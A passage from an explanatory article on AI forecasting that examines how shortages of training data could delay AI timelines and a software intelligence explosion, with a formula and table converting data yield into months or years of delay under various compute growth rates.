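With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for when AI could do all of a developer's coding. Lifland informally moved this to mid-2032, citing possible data bottlenecks as well as unknown errors in the model, and guessed that including data would delay the date "a bit". Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo left the median unchanged, but said that models needing far more data than people do was one of two limitations that seemed especially plausible.

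Expert surveys give little help in estimating how much a shortage of data would matter, because answers to similar questions can differ by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

### Data during rapid automation

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an essay on whether data bottlenecks could stop a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. The essay distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers can lack quantity (more examples like those they have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (examples of skills missing from the data).

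Its author thinks the limited quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Gaps in what the data covers could also delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of public code but little record of how good researchers choose experiments. To fill them, developers might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for many parts of the job.

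Data quality could become a problem once AI systems match the best human experts. Until then, developers can improve data by filtering out bad pages or paying specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Beyond the human level, AI systems would have to create better examples than people can provide, probably by using more compute on each one. The author admits that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data, which would make earlier forecasts of an explosion, including the author's own, too aggressive.

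Training data would also be scarce for new methods. Current models work well with the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that explain or use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, almost no training data would cover it. Models that need many examples would be worse at improving the replacement than the Transformer until developers generated enough material about it or made models learn from fewer examples.

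The essay concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it. Suppose each doubling of research speed takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the *AI 2027* model, so that three successive doublings take 1, 0.7 and 0.49 years. If poor data makes each one take 50 per cent longer, they take 1.5, 1.05 and 0.74 years, and progress still accelerates.

That argument holds only if the handicap stays about the same. If poor data made each step harder by a growing factor, progress would stop accelerating once that factor rose by more than 43 per cent per step (1/0.7 = 1.43). Progress may also fail to accelerate even without a separate data problem. In the median case of the newer AI Futures Model, with better choice of experiments as the only source of progress, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Doublings get faster in only 38 per cent of its simulations.

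### From yield to delay

A forecast without a data term can still take account of a shortage. Since matching a run on good text takes 1/q times the compute at a yield of q, a developer has to wait until it has that much compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

delay = ln(1/q) / ln(g)

The table uses Epoch AI's recent estimate of fivefold growth, the fourfold growth in its 2024 forecast, and two rates from the discussion of a slowdown after 2028.

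| Yield | Compute grows 5 times a year | 4 times | 1.55 times | 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 6 months | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.3 | 9 months | 10 months | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.1 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 5.3 years | 6.8 years |

Halving the yield causes a delay of half a year when compute grows fourfold a year and about two years when it grows 1.4-fold. If synthetic text is as good as human writing but generating it doubles the total compute, the delay is the same as for a yield of 0.5.

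For Nesov's 2028 run, which has a yield of 0.52 to 0.69, the delay caused by repeating data depends heavily on how fast compute grows. The repetition would set a developer back by 4 to 6 months if compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year, and by 1.1 to 1.9 years if it grows by a factor of 1.4.

In models based on effective compute, g should include efficiency gains as well as growth in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and halving the yield delays the forecast by only about three months. But if some of those efficiency gains came from better data, a data shortage could reduce g as well as q. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, which at fourfold growth is equivalent to a yield of about 0.12, though most of that adjustment probably reflects other doubts about the model.

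Delays are longer when a developer has no more text of any kind and can only enlarge its model. Under the 2022 exponents, a gain that would otherwise take 10 times the compute then takes 24 times, which adds about eight months if compute grows fourfold a year. A gain that would otherwise take 30 times the compute takes 900 times, which adds two and a half years.

The formula gives a one-time delay because it assumes that yield falls once and then stays constant. If yield keeps falling, progress becomes permanently slower. For example, if yield falls by 20 per cent each year because developers must use progressively worse text, fourfold annual growth in compute amounts to 3.2-fold useful growth, which makes progress about 16 per cent slower on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, useful growth is 1.12-fold and progress is about two-thirds slower.
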